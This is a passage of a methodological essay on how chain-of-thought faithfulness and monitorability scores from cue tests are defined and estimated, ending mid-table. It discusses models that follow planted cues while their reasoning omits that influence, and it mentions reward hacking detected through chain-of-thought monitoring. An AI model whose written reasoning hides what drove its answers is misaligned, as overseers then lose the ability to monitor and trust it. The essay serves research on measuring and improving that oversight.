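# Choosing a causal estimand for chain-of-thought faithfulness

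## How faithfulness scores are built and what an estimand is

Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer reflects what produced the answer. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, most current models write a passage of reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering. This passage reads like an explanation of the answer, but it may be inaccurate because the model may have reached the answer for a reason that doesn't appear in the text.

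Developers care about faithfulness because they use chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI already does this to detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by using a trick instead of doing the task. The company also plans to publish scores for its future frontier reasoning models. People are likely to compare models using these scores, and how useful those comparisons are depends on how well the measured quantity is defined.

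Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the usual definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Researchers measure proxies for faithfulness because they cannot observe that process directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that no gold-standard metric exists without a ground truth for the model's underlying reasoning, and that human raters do not solve this problem because they cannot see inside the model.

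### Sampling a chain of thought

A model can produce a different chain of thought and a different answer each time it runs on the same prompt, because it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. A rollout is one such run, including its chain of thought and answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes this process as two draws, first a chain of thought that depends on the prompt, then an answer that depends on both the prompt and the chain. Information in the prompt can therefore affect the answer through the written reasoning or without passing through it.

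*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single rollout is not enough to support claims about what caused an answer, and that researchers should study the whole distribution of rollouts. Many experiments still use one run per prompt with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. In principle, the model then always takes its most likely next token, but in practice some variation remains.

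### Cue tests and edit tests

In one family of tests, the experimenter changes the question by adding a cue that points to a particular answer, then checks whether the model follows the cue and whether the chain of thought mentions its influence. Turpin and colleagues started this line of work in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed these features but left them out of their explanations.

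*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) applies the design to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. One example question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly answers "Mississippian". The experimenters then add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", and the model answers "Hohokam". This pair of rollouts is a flip because the model gives the hinted answer with the cue but not without it. A second language model then reads the cued chain of thought and judges whether it says that the professor's opinion influenced the answer. Repeating the cue's wording is not enough. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of its flips,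 against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. Chua and Evans note that the tasks are artificial and that describing a cue's influence is only one aspect of faithfulness.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in the same year with six types of cue and found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six types to test 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. The score is the share of flips whose chain of thought acknowledges the cue. Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%.

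DeepSeek-R1 has at least three published acknowledgment rates, 59%, 39% and 74.8%. Young attributes the gap between the last two to more explicit cues, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model since the earlier test. These explanations are reasonable, and they mean that an acknowledgment rate depends on the cue, the judge and the set of questions as much as on the model.

The other family of tests keeps the question fixed and alters the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues collected 100 chains of thought per problem on eight multiple-choice tasks, mostly from a model with 175 billion parameters, and altered them in four ways. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. They paraphrased the opening part, and they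 replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is removed, the model had probably reached it beforehand and the removed text had no effect on it.

The results varied by task. On a set of algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, while on three sets of mostly school-level science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. Each test rules out one way of being unfaithful, and Lanham and colleagues did not treat any one of them as proof of faithfulness. Later work still often uses them as scores. *CASE* (2026) proposes a training method for more faithful reasoning. One of its metrics is the share of 500 answers that change when dots replace the chain of thought, and a higher share counts as more faithful.

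In the terms of *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a cue test measures whether the model discloses an influence on its answer, and an edit test measures whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues collected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the cue, then pasted growing portions of each into a prompt without the cue. The model's rate of hinted answers rose, usually gradually, as the pasted portion grew. Those chains fail a cue test even though their text affected the answer, so a chain can do well on one test and badly on the other. How much of a cue's effect is transmitted through the text is a separate estimand, with its own difficulties. The scores that labs and researchers most often use to compare models on disclosure come from cue tests.

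### Faithfulness and monitorability

OpenAI's researchers prefer a related concept, monitorability. Guan and colleagues define it as whether a monitor (a person or another model) can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The relevant information has to be in the text, and the monitor has to be able to understand it.

Guan and colleagues use long multiplication as an example. A model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 may use the fact without writing it down. Its chain of thought is then strictly unfaithful, because it omits a step of the computation, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow all of the reasoning. They conclude that full faithfulness is a stricter requirement than useful monitoring needs. This is the first of two reasons for their preference, and the second is that faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure in practice.

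The multiplication example establishes the first reason. But the reverse can also happen, when a chain of thought lets a reader predict an action correctly but omits the motive for it, and some purposes require knowing the motive. The second reason is weaker for cue tests than it seems. OpenAI's score for them is meant to credit a monitor for detecting answers that the cue caused. Whether a cue caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without it, which nobody observes. Renaming faithfulness to monitorability doesn't solve that problem. The problem also matters beyond OpenAI because other developers have begun to adopt the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) evaluates a new model with OpenAI's published tests, sampling 30 responses with the cue or other intervention and 30 without, and adopts OpenAI's procedure for selecting which items count.

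### Estimand, estimator, estimate

Statisticians use separate terms for a question and the method that answers it. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a guide for medical researchers, defines the estimand as the exact effect that a study is meant to quantify, the estimator as the statistical method for computing it, and the estimate as the resulting number.

Suppose a commuter wants to know whether cycling to work is faster than taking the bus. Her estimand could be the average number of minutes that cycling saves across all working mornings in the year. Her estimator is to toss a coin every morning for three months, cycle on heads, take the bus on tails, and subtract the average cycling time from the average bus time. Her estimate is six minutes. A colleague does the same but counts only dry mornings, and gets nine minutes. Neither has made an error, because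 one estimated the saving across all mornings and the other estimated it across dry mornings. They can't settle which number is the right one until they specify which mornings they mean.

Medical trials can also give different estimates depending on the question asked. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022) describes a diabetes trial that compared weekly with daily insulin. The estimated difference in glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar, was −0.18 percentage points if every patient had kept to the assigned regimen and taken no additional treatment, and −0.09 regardless of what patients actually took. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. None of the 255 trials in the review clearly stated every part of its estimand. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) criticises quantitative social science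 for the same problem and recommends that researchers state their target in terms that exist outside any statistical model.

Kahan and colleagues break an estimand into five parts: the population, the conditions under comparison, the outcome, the summary measure, and how to handle events that happen after the study begins and affect what the outcomes mean. Most of these are easy to specify for a cue test. The conditions are cue and no cue, the outcome is acknowledgment, and the summary measure is a percentage. The population is harder to specify because flips happen after the cue has gone in. If a score counts only flips, its population depends on the model's own behaviour.

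### Potential outcomes

Statisticians use potential outcomes to define what it means for a cue to cause an answer. Each of the commuter's mornings has two potential travel times, one if she cycles and one if she takes the bus. The effect of cycling that morning is the difference between them, but she learns only one of the two. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) pictures this as a table with a row for each unit and a column for each condition, where a researcher can observe only half of the entries. The commuter can still estimate the average effect, because the coin toss makes the cycling and bus mornings alike on average, and the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences.

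For a cue test, let Y(1) be 1 if the model would give the hinted answer with the cue present and 0 otherwise, and define Y(0) the same way for the prompt without the cue. Their averages, p1 and p0, are the probabilities of the hinted answer in the cued and uncued arms. The total effect of the cue is p1 − p0, which is easy to estimate from repeated rollouts of both arms. An answer is cue-driven when Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, meaning that the model gives the hinted answer with the cue and would not have given it otherwise. Each rollout shows only one of these two values, so an experiment of this kind cannot identify which hinted answers are cue-driven, however many rollouts it includes.

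### One item, several answers

An item is one question paired with one cue. For example, suppose that on one item the model gives the hinted answer in 30% of uncued rollouts (p0 = 0.3) and 60% of cued rollouts (p1 = 0.6). Among the cued rollouts with the hinted answer, 40% have a chain of thought that acknowledges the cue, so the observed acknowledgment rate is a = 0.4. Out of 100 cued rollouts, the model gives the hinted answer in 60, acknowledging the cue in 24 of those and not in the other 36.

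We also assume that these rates are exact and that the judge makes no mistakes. Real judges do make mistakes. For example, two judging procedures that Young applied to the same 10,276 flips gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Even without such errors, several different values can be calculated for this model's faithfulness on this item.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted answers in the cued arm that acknowledge the cue | 24 / 60 | 40% |
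| Cued rollouts that give the hinted answer and do not acknowledge the cue | 36 / 100 | 36% |
| Acknowledgment rate divided by the attributable share | 0.4 / 0.5 | 80% |
| Cue-driven answers that acknowledge the cue (causal recall) | not determined by the data | 0% to 80% |

The 40% is the plainest reading. An objection to it is that the model gives the hinted answer 30% of the time with no cue at all, and when it would have given that answer anyway it has no influence to confess. The 80% responds to this objection. At least half of the cued hinted answers must be due to the cue, since the rate doubled from 30% to 60%; this minimum is the attributable share, R = (p1 − p0)/p1 = 0.5. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 sets the 24 acknowledgments against 30 answers instead of 60. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores each question in this way, capping the result at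 100%, and the same ratio is the part of OpenAI's score that rewards detection. (OpenAI's full score also penalises false alarms.)

The 80% depends on the generous assumption that every acknowledgment falls on an answer that the cue caused. Fu and colleagues derive bounds showing that the true share of cue-driven answers with an acknowledgment could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. The 36% measures failure instead of success, and it is useful to someone who reads every cued transcript and wants to know how often a hinted answer will appear without an acknowledgment of the cue.

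A paper could report any of these as faithfulness. A reader who sees 40% for one model and 80% for another might conclude that the second is twice as faithful, even though the two could have behaved identically.

### Three choices that change the answer

Published scores differ in which of these quantities they report. Their meaning also depends on three decisions in the study's design.

One option is to count only flips. In the running example, an uncued rollout and a cued rollout picked at random form a flip 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). With only one item, counting only flips doesn't change the acknowledgment rate, because the two rollouts are independent. The cue is acknowledged in 40% of flips, just as it is in 40% of all cued hinted answers. With many items, the score becomes an average that gives more weight to items that flip often, and those items differ between models. In Young's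 data, the average share of cued runs that ended in a flip was 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Their acknowledgment rates, 73.1% and 68.3%, therefore come from different sets of cases.

Random sampling can also produce a flip. Two uncued rollouts of the example item would give a different answer first and the hinted one second 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), so a flip is weak evidence that the cue had any effect on that occasion. Chua and Evans set the temperature to zero and still found that models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time for reasons other than the cue, while cues made the reasoning models switch about 10% to 30% of the time. Noise on that scale is tolerable for a strong cue but a serious problem for a weak one. Macar and colleagues ran every question 100 times with the cue and 100 times without it, which gives good estimates of p0 and p1. It also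 raises the question of what "would have answered otherwise" means for a model whose answers are partly a matter of chance.

The remaining choice is which items to keep. Scores that divide by the attributable share make no sense where the cue has no positive effect, so they need a filter, but filters vary in strictness. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* keeps every question with a positive effect. Macar and colleagues required an effect of more than 10 percentage points. Guan and colleagues estimate the effect from 18 of the 30 rollouts in each arm and keep the item if the estimate exceeds 1.96 times its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error). The running example, with an effect of 30 points, passes Macar and colleagues' filter almost every time. Under Guan and colleagues' rule, the standard error would be about 16 points and the threshold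 about 31, so the same item would be kept roughly half the time.

Some studies also filter by whether the answer was correct. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives a condition under which this filtering reverses a ranking, and recommends using every chain of thought wherever the test allows. In a cue test like Young's, where every cue points to a wrong answer, keeping only correct answers would exclude every rollout that followed the cue.

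## What a score conditioned on answer flips averages

The standard cue-test score is the share of flips whose chain of thought acknowledges the cue. Young likewise says a cue influenced the model if and only if the pair is a flip. The score is still used regularly. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training reward for more faithful reasoning, evaluates models with it. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) also use it in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, with an adjustment for chance from Chen and colleagues' 2025 study.

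### The case for counting only flips

Researchers restrict the score to flips, where the cue changes the answer, because not mentioning the cue looks like a fault in those cases. Suppose the model answers "Mississippian" without the professor's opinion and "Hohokam" with it. The opinion seems to have changed the answer, so a chain of thought that argues for "Hohokam" from archaeology alone omits the real reason. If the opinion had made no difference, a chain of thought that didn't mention it would not be omitting a reason for the answer.

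This argument depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: a cue that didn't change the answer had no influence worth reporting, a flip shows that the cue caused the answer, and faithful reasoning must mention whatever caused the answer.

A cue can affect the reasoning without changing the answer. Suppose a model could solve an algebra problem unaided but copies the solution from the prompt instead. The answer is the same, but a chain of thought that presents a derivation would misdescribe where the answer came from. For this reason, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, treat the attributable share as a lower bound on how often the cue influenced the hinted answers. The cue may also have influenced answers that other evidence or luck would have produced anyway. Comparing answers can't show how common such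 cases are, and the flip rule drops them whenever the uncued run gives the hinted answer.

The restriction also means that the score ignores acknowledgments in rollouts where the answer didn't switch. Chua and Evans describe it as recall, the share of answers changed by the cue that come with an acknowledgment. A model that claimed in every rollout that the professor had influenced it would score 100%, so Chua and Evans also measured precision, the share of acknowledgments that come from rollouts where the answer switched. Reasoning models still led on a measure that combines the two.

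It is more doubtful whether a flip shows causation. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which a small Llama model answers E to a maths problem. When given a cue pointing to B, the correct answer, the model writes a coherent derivation of B and never mentions the cue. It may have taken the answer from the cue and built a derivation to fit, or it may have solved the problem on its second attempt. Because the two runs used separate random draws, Angdembay and colleagues treat the pair as an observed difference between two samples, which doesn't establish what the cued run would have done without the cue.

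Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread across a large network into a short text, so it must omit things, but what it includes can still be accurate. They tested this by sampling each item 128 times and estimating the probability that at least one of k flipped rollouts acknowledges the cue. With a professor cue, this probability reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the cue was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares, extra samples barely raised it. They interpret the rise for professor cues as a sign of incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness.

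The experiment is weak evidence for that interpretation because the chance of at least one acknowledgment grows with k whenever acknowledgment is possible. A model that acknowledged the cue in only 13% of rollouts on every item would reach 0.89 at k = 16. Someone monitoring a deployed model usually has only one chain of thought to read.

The conceptual objection is stronger. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes cues as changing the rate at which a model gives an answer. If the cue slightly shifts many small choices, there may be no single step at which the model switched and could have reported switching. But an omission still matters to a reader who wants to catch hidden influences, whatever its cause. The objection therefore applies mainly to calling the score "faithfulness", and less to calling it "acknowledgment rate".

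### What the score estimates

Suppose a researcher samples each arm of an item once and independently. The pair is a flip if the uncued run gives some other answer, which has probability 1 − p0, and the cued run gives the hinted answer, which has probability p1. The item therefore produces a flip with probability

w = (1 − p0) × p1.

The cued chain of thought acknowledges the cue in a share a of the cued hinted answers. Because the runs are independent, requiring a particular uncued answer leaves this share unchanged. The probability of a flip with an acknowledgment is w × a. Over a large set of items, the score approaches

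(sum of w × a) / (sum of w),

which is a mean of the items' acknowledgment rates, with each item weighted by how often it flips.

The flip requirement was meant to exclude hinted answers that the model would have given anyway. Within an item it excludes none of them, so the running example scores 40% with or without it. The requirement only changes how much each item counts. It gives less weight to items where the model nearly always gives the hinted answer without the cue, but the weights don't correspond to the size of the cue's effect.

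| p0 | p1 | Total effect | Pairs that flip | Pairs that would flip if neither run had the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 21% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 12% | 24% |

The cue has the same total effect on the first three items, yet the score weights them differently. The cleanest item, where the model never gives the hinted answer without the cue, gets the least weight. Items on which the cue has no effect still produce flips, and they produce the most when the model gives the hinted answer half the time. Even in the last row, where the cue makes the model less likely to give the hinted answer, 12% of pairs are flips. When a cue had no effect, the model is right not to mention it, but the score counts each such flip as a failure to acknowledge the cue.

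In Young's results, cues framed as unauthorised access to the answer key produced 3,232 flips, and the model acknowledged the cue in 79.4% of them. Cues claiming that the model had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation produced only 650 flips, with acknowledgment in 35.5%. The overall rate of 69.7% pools the flips from five types of cue, so types with more flips count for more. Giving the five types equal weight would make it 63.3%. Both averages are legitimate. The pooled rate is about six points higher because the cues that flipped answers most often were also the ones that models acknowledged most often.

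The score's precision depends on how the uncued answers are collected. Young ran each question once per model without a cue and compared that answer with the answers under all six cues, which pointed to the same wrong option. An unusual uncued answer therefore affected six comparisons. This doesn't shift the expected score much, but it clusters the flips, so a margin of error that treats them as independent will be too narrow. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a thirty-model replication of Chen and colleagues' study, likewise cautions that asking a question with six cues does not yield six independent data points.

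### Two models that acknowledge equally often

Because the weights depend on the model, two models can acknowledge the cue at the same rates on each type of item and still receive different scores. Suppose a test has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. Models A and B both acknowledge the cue in 90% of their flips on easy items and 30% on hard ones. Neither ever gives the hinted answer without the cue, so there are no chance flips. Both models follow the cue on 10% of easy items, but on hard items A follows it 40% of the time and B 10%.

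| | Easy flips | Acknowledged | Hard flips | Acknowledged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 9 | 40 | 12 | 21/50 = 42% |
| Model B | 10 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 12/20 = 60% |

The 18-point difference arises entirely because A follows cues on hard items more often than B does. The overall ranking can even contradict the item-level rates. If A acknowledged 95% of its easy flips and 40% of its hard ones, it would have a higher rate than B on both kinds of item but still score lower overall, at 51%.

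The numbers are invented, but difficulty does affect how often models follow cues. In the thirty-model replication, almost every model followed incorrect cues more often on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU's easier general-knowledge questions. Models that find different questions hard will therefore tend to have different flip weights, even on the same test.

One could defend the 42% as the right figure for someone who plans to use model A on this mix of questions and wants to know how often it discloses the cue when the cue sways it. That rate should give more weight to the cases where the model is swayed more often, and in this example, with no chance flips, the score equals it exactly. But the score is a poor basis for saying that B is more candid than A, because it mixes how readily a model follows cues with how readily it mentions them.

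The same mixture can mislead someone comparing two versions of one system. Luo and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. The flip-based score fell from 0.225 to 0.019 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.120 to 0 for Gemma-4-12B, which looks like a large drop in faithfulness. But the correlation between how much each part of the prompt affects the answer and how often the explanation credits that part rose from 0.27 to 0.48 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.57 for Gemma. The flip-based score could have fallen because the instruction eliminated the flips in which the model openly deferred to the user and left those in which it deferred without saying so. It could also have fallen because the instruction discouraged the model from mentioning an opinion that it was still following.

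Their own method pushes the score in the opposite direction. It first asks the model for an answer and an explanation, then has a second model delete every part of the prompt that the explanation doesn't credit, and finally asks the question again. If the explanation ignored the cue, the cue is absent when the model gives its final answer. Luo and colleagues prove that a deterministic model using this procedure scores exactly 1, provided the second model makes no mistakes and some flips remain. Users benefit because the procedure removes the hidden influence, but the underlying model is no more likely to acknowledge a cue than before. The score rises because the procedure removes the unacknowledged flips from the count. The proof needs determinism because a model that samples its answers could give the hinted one by chance after the cue was deleted, and that would count as an unacknowledged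 flip.

### Correcting for chance flips

Chen and colleagues adjusted their score because some answers flip by chance. As Luo and colleagues restate it, the adjustment divides the raw share of flips that are acknowledged by α (0 < α ≤ 1) and caps the result at 1, where α represents the share of flips that chance does not explain. With α = 0.9, a raw score of 45% becomes 50%. Like division by the attributable share, this treats every acknowledgment as coming from an answer that the cue caused.

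To find α, the researcher needs to know how many flips happen by chance, which can't be read directly from one pair of runs per item. According to the thirty-model replication, the correction assumes that switches unrelated to the cue are spread evenly across the answer options. On a four-option question, a model whose uncued answer was not the hinted one can switch to the hinted option or to either of two others. Under this assumption, the number of chance flips should be about half the number of switches to those two. Suppose 20% of pairs are flips and another 4% are switches between options that the cue doesn't point to. About 2% of pairs would then be chance flips, which is a tenth of all flips, so α would be 0.9.

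Under this assumption, chance was a modest problem in Chua and Evans's experiments. Between 1% and 5% of answers changed for unrelated reasons, and a third of those would land on the hinted option. Since 10% to 30% of answers switched with a cue, chance would explain between 1% and 17% of flips.

Choosing the hinted option at random makes the assumption safer. On a given question, a model's chance switches may all go to one tempting alternative. But if the cue is equally likely to point to any of the three options the model didn't choose, it will point to that alternative a third of the time, and the errors will tend to cancel over many questions.

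The error can be large on a single item. In the running example, suppose the uncued answers are split between the model's favourite option (50%), the hinted option (30%) and two others (10% each). With the cue, the shares become 30%, 60%, 5% and 5%. Flips make up 42% of pairs, and chance alone would produce flips in 21%. The correct factor is therefore 0.5, which is also the attributable share, and the corrected score is 80%. But switches between unhinted options make up only 12% of pairs. Under the uniform assumption, the estimated rate of chance flips is therefore 6%, which gives an α of 0.86 and a corrected score of 47%.

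The estimate is wrong for two reasons. The hinted option was already the model's second choice, so it received more than its share of chance switches. The cue also drew answers away from the other options, which made random switching look rarer than it was. Randomising the hinted option fixes the first problem on average, but a strong cue will still suppress the switches to other options that the correction relies on.

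The assumption clearly fails when the cue points to the correct answer. A correct cue can only produce a flip on a question that the model got wrong without it, and models often get such questions right on a second try even without the cue. In the thirty-model replication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. These switches all land on the hinted option, so the score counts a chain of thought as unfaithful when it honestly reports the solution without mentioning the cue.

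This matters for one of the replication's main results, that models acknowledge incorrect cues more often than correct ones. With Chen and colleagues' correction applied unchanged, the median gap was 34 percentage points. The experimenters then ran each initially wrong question five times in total without the cue and dropped every question that the model ever got right, which removed about 41% of them. The median gap shrank to 19 points, though all thirty models still had a gap. Some of the reduction may have occurred because the remaining questions were harder for the model. Even so, it suggests that a substantial part of the original gap came from models solving problems on their own, which the existing correction had missed.

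*CRoS* reduces chance flips through its test design. It keeps questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, adds cues that point to wrong answers, and uses open-ended questions so that a random guess is unlikely to match the hinted answer. These choices push p0 towards zero. When p0 is zero, every flip is cue-driven and each item's weight is p1.

Correcting for chance flips doesn't remove the weights. Models A and B had no chance flips, so α would be 1 for both and their scores would stay at 42% and 60%. No version of the correction can close that gap, because it adjusts for flips that the cue didn't cause, but not for the mix of items that supply the flips caused by the cue.

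### Showing that unfaithfulness exists

Defenders of flip conditioning can reply that early studies didn't need an accurate rate. Turpin and colleagues wanted to show that models sometimes give explanations that omit what influenced their answers, and reliable flips are enough for that. Suppose a model answers "Mississippian" in 100 out of 100 runs without the professor's opinion and "Hohokam" in all 100 runs with it, and never mentions the professor. If its chains of thought gave the full basis for its answers, deleting the opinion wouldn't change them. It does, so the chains left something out. This argument needs only one item and holds however items are weighted. Researchers who run each prompt once rely on greedy decoding (temperature zero) to make the flip reliable.

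When answers vary between runs, comparing rates can establish the same thing. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) takes the rate at which models follow a cue without saying so and subtracts the rate at which they give the hinted answer with no cue present. In the running example, this is 36% minus 30%. The model would have given the hinted answer anyway in at most 30 of every 100 cued rollouts, so at least 6 of the 36 that follow the cue silently must be caused by the cue. With a simple cue, the difference was positive for every model in the paper, though its size varied about tenfold. With a complex cue, it was rarely positive, but it reached 17 percentage points for Qwen3.5-122B.

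Bürger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a more realistic task, a difficult medical diagnosis. They estimate that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses in cases where the model needed a chain of thought to reach the answer. This influence was almost never stated in the chains of thought. Both arguments work without identifying which particular answers the cue or the patient's sex influenced.

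Estimating how often a model discloses a cue's influence is harder than proving that silent influence happens, because a rate requires a denominator. Finding 100 answers that a cue silently caused is enough for the proof, but the model's disclosure rate would be under 1% if the cue caused 101 answers in total and could be as high as 99% if it caused 10,000. Chance flips don't undermine the proof unless they could explain all the silent cases, but they inflate the denominator of a rate, and by different amounts for different models. Comparing two models' disclosure rates therefore requires knowing how many answers the cue caused in each, which a count of flips doesn't show.

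## Principal strata and the answers a cue caused

Medical statisticians face a similar difficulty because patients don't always take the treatment they are assigned in a trial. The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment gave randomly selected households the chance to apply for Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some of those selected enrolled because of the offer, and others would have enrolled anyway. As Park, Lu and Yang explain in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026), the observed outcomes of people who took up such an offer don't reveal the outcomes of those who did so because of it. The hinted answers in a cued arm are mixed in the same way, since the model gave some of them because of the cue and would have given others without it.

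Angrist, Imbens and Rubin addressed this problem in 1996 by classifying patients according to what they would do under each assignment. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young, 2025) describes the four types. A complier takes the treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise. An always-taker takes it under either assignment, a never-taker takes it under neither, and a defier does the opposite of their assignment.

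In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin extended the idea from taking a treatment to any variable measured after treatment begins. They called the resulting groups principal strata. A patient's stratum depends on what would happen under both assignments, so the actual assignment can't change it. The difference between treated and untreated outcomes within a stratum is therefore a causal effect, because it compares the same people under two conditions.

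Grouping patients by what they did doesn't have this advantage. Papazoglou and colleagues base their simulations on a trial of a breathing machine for 310 pregnant women with sleep apnoea, in which about a third of those assigned the machine complied. The researchers found a 2.2 mmHg reduction in diastolic blood pressure when they compared all the women by assignment, and a 3.2 mmHg reduction when they kept only the women who had followed their assignment. The larger figure may be closer to the benefit of using the machine. But women who keep using it may also differ in health from those who stop, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

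Bowden, Bornkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework*, give the same warning about comparing patients by their biomarker response one month into treatment. The response happens after randomisation, and whatever made a patient respond may also affect the final outcome. An international guideline for drug trials lists the principal stratum as one strategy for handling such events. Researchers who use it define the population by what would have happened under the assigned conditions instead of by what they observed.

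### Four strata for one item

In a cue test, adding the cue corresponds to assigning the treatment, and giving the hinted answer corresponds to taking it. Suppose each run has a definite answer under both conditions, though random sampling complicates this assumption. Every run then belongs to one of four strata. In the running example, where the model gives the hinted answer in 30% of uncued runs and 60% of cued runs, the strata could have either set of sizes below, or anything in between.

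| Stratum | Answer without the cue | Answer with the cue | Equivalent in a trial | Runs per 100, smallest cue-driven group | Runs per 100, largest cue-driven group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted answer either way | hinted | hinted | always-taker | 30 | 0 |
| Only with the cue | other | hinted | complier | 30 | 60 |
| Only without the cue | hinted | other | defier | 0 | 30 |
| Never | other | other | never-taker | 40 | 10 |

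Cue-driven answers come from the "only with the cue" stratum. Each of the 60 hinted answers in the cued arm comes from either that stratum or the "either way" stratum, and the data are consistent with 30 to 60 of them being cue-driven.

This mixing can make equally open models look different. Suppose models C and D both acknowledge the cue in 60% of their cue-driven answers and never acknowledge it otherwise. Both give the hinted answer in 60 out of 100 cued runs. Without the cue, C gives it 30% of the time and D never does. If the cue never pushes either model away from the hinted answer, C has 30 cue-driven answers and acknowledges the cue in 18 of them, while D has 60 and acknowledges it in 36. Their observed acknowledgment rates among hinted answers are 18/60 = 30% and 36/60 = 60%. D looks twice as open because C's rate includes 30 answers that C would have given without the cue.

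### Causal recall and its bounds

Let A(1) be 1 if the judge finds an acknowledgment in the cued run and 0 otherwise. Causal recall, the share of cue-driven answers with an acknowledgment, is then

Pr(A(1) = 1 | Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0).

Models C and D both have a causal recall of 60%. Causal recall is calculated from the judge's findings without correcting them, so a more lenient judge would give the same model a higher causal recall.

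Fu and colleagues require the two arms to differ only in the cue, with the same model, decoding settings and judge, and with every run starting afresh. If the cue also raises the rate of hinted answers, so that p1 is greater than p0, they prove that

max(0, (a + R − 1)/R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, a/R).

The proof begins by finding the minimum share of cue-driven answers. The cued rate p1 is the share of runs in "either way" plus the share in "only with the cue". The uncued rate p0 is the share in "either way" plus the share in "only without the cue". Subtracting p0 from p1 leaves the share in "only with the cue" minus the share in "only without the cue". The latter can't be negative, so the share in "only with the cue" is at least p1 − p0. Dividing by p1 shows that π, the cue-driven share of hinted answers in the cued arm, is at least R = (p1 − p0)/p1.

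The observed acknowledgment rate is an average over the cue-driven answers and the rest:

a = π × causal recall + (1 − π) × q,

where q is the acknowledgment rate among hinted answers that the model would have given anyway. Nobody observes q, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible causal recall, a/π. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest, 1 − (1 − a)/π. The share π is also unknown, but a larger π lowers the first value and raises the second. The range is therefore widest when π equals its minimum, R, and bounds calculated there also hold for every larger π. Substituting R for π, and keeping the results between 0 and 1, gives the theorem.

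In the running example, the 24 acknowledgments could all fall on the 30 answers that the cue must have caused, for a causal recall of 80%, or all on the other 30, for a causal recall of zero. Suppose instead that the model acknowledges the cue in 42 of the 60 answers, so that a is 0.7. All 30 cue-driven answers could be among the 42, for a causal recall of 100%. The other answers can account for at most 30 of the acknowledgments, so at least 12 must fall on cue-driven answers, for a causal recall of at least 40%.

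| p0 | p1 | a | R | Range for causal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | exactly 40% |
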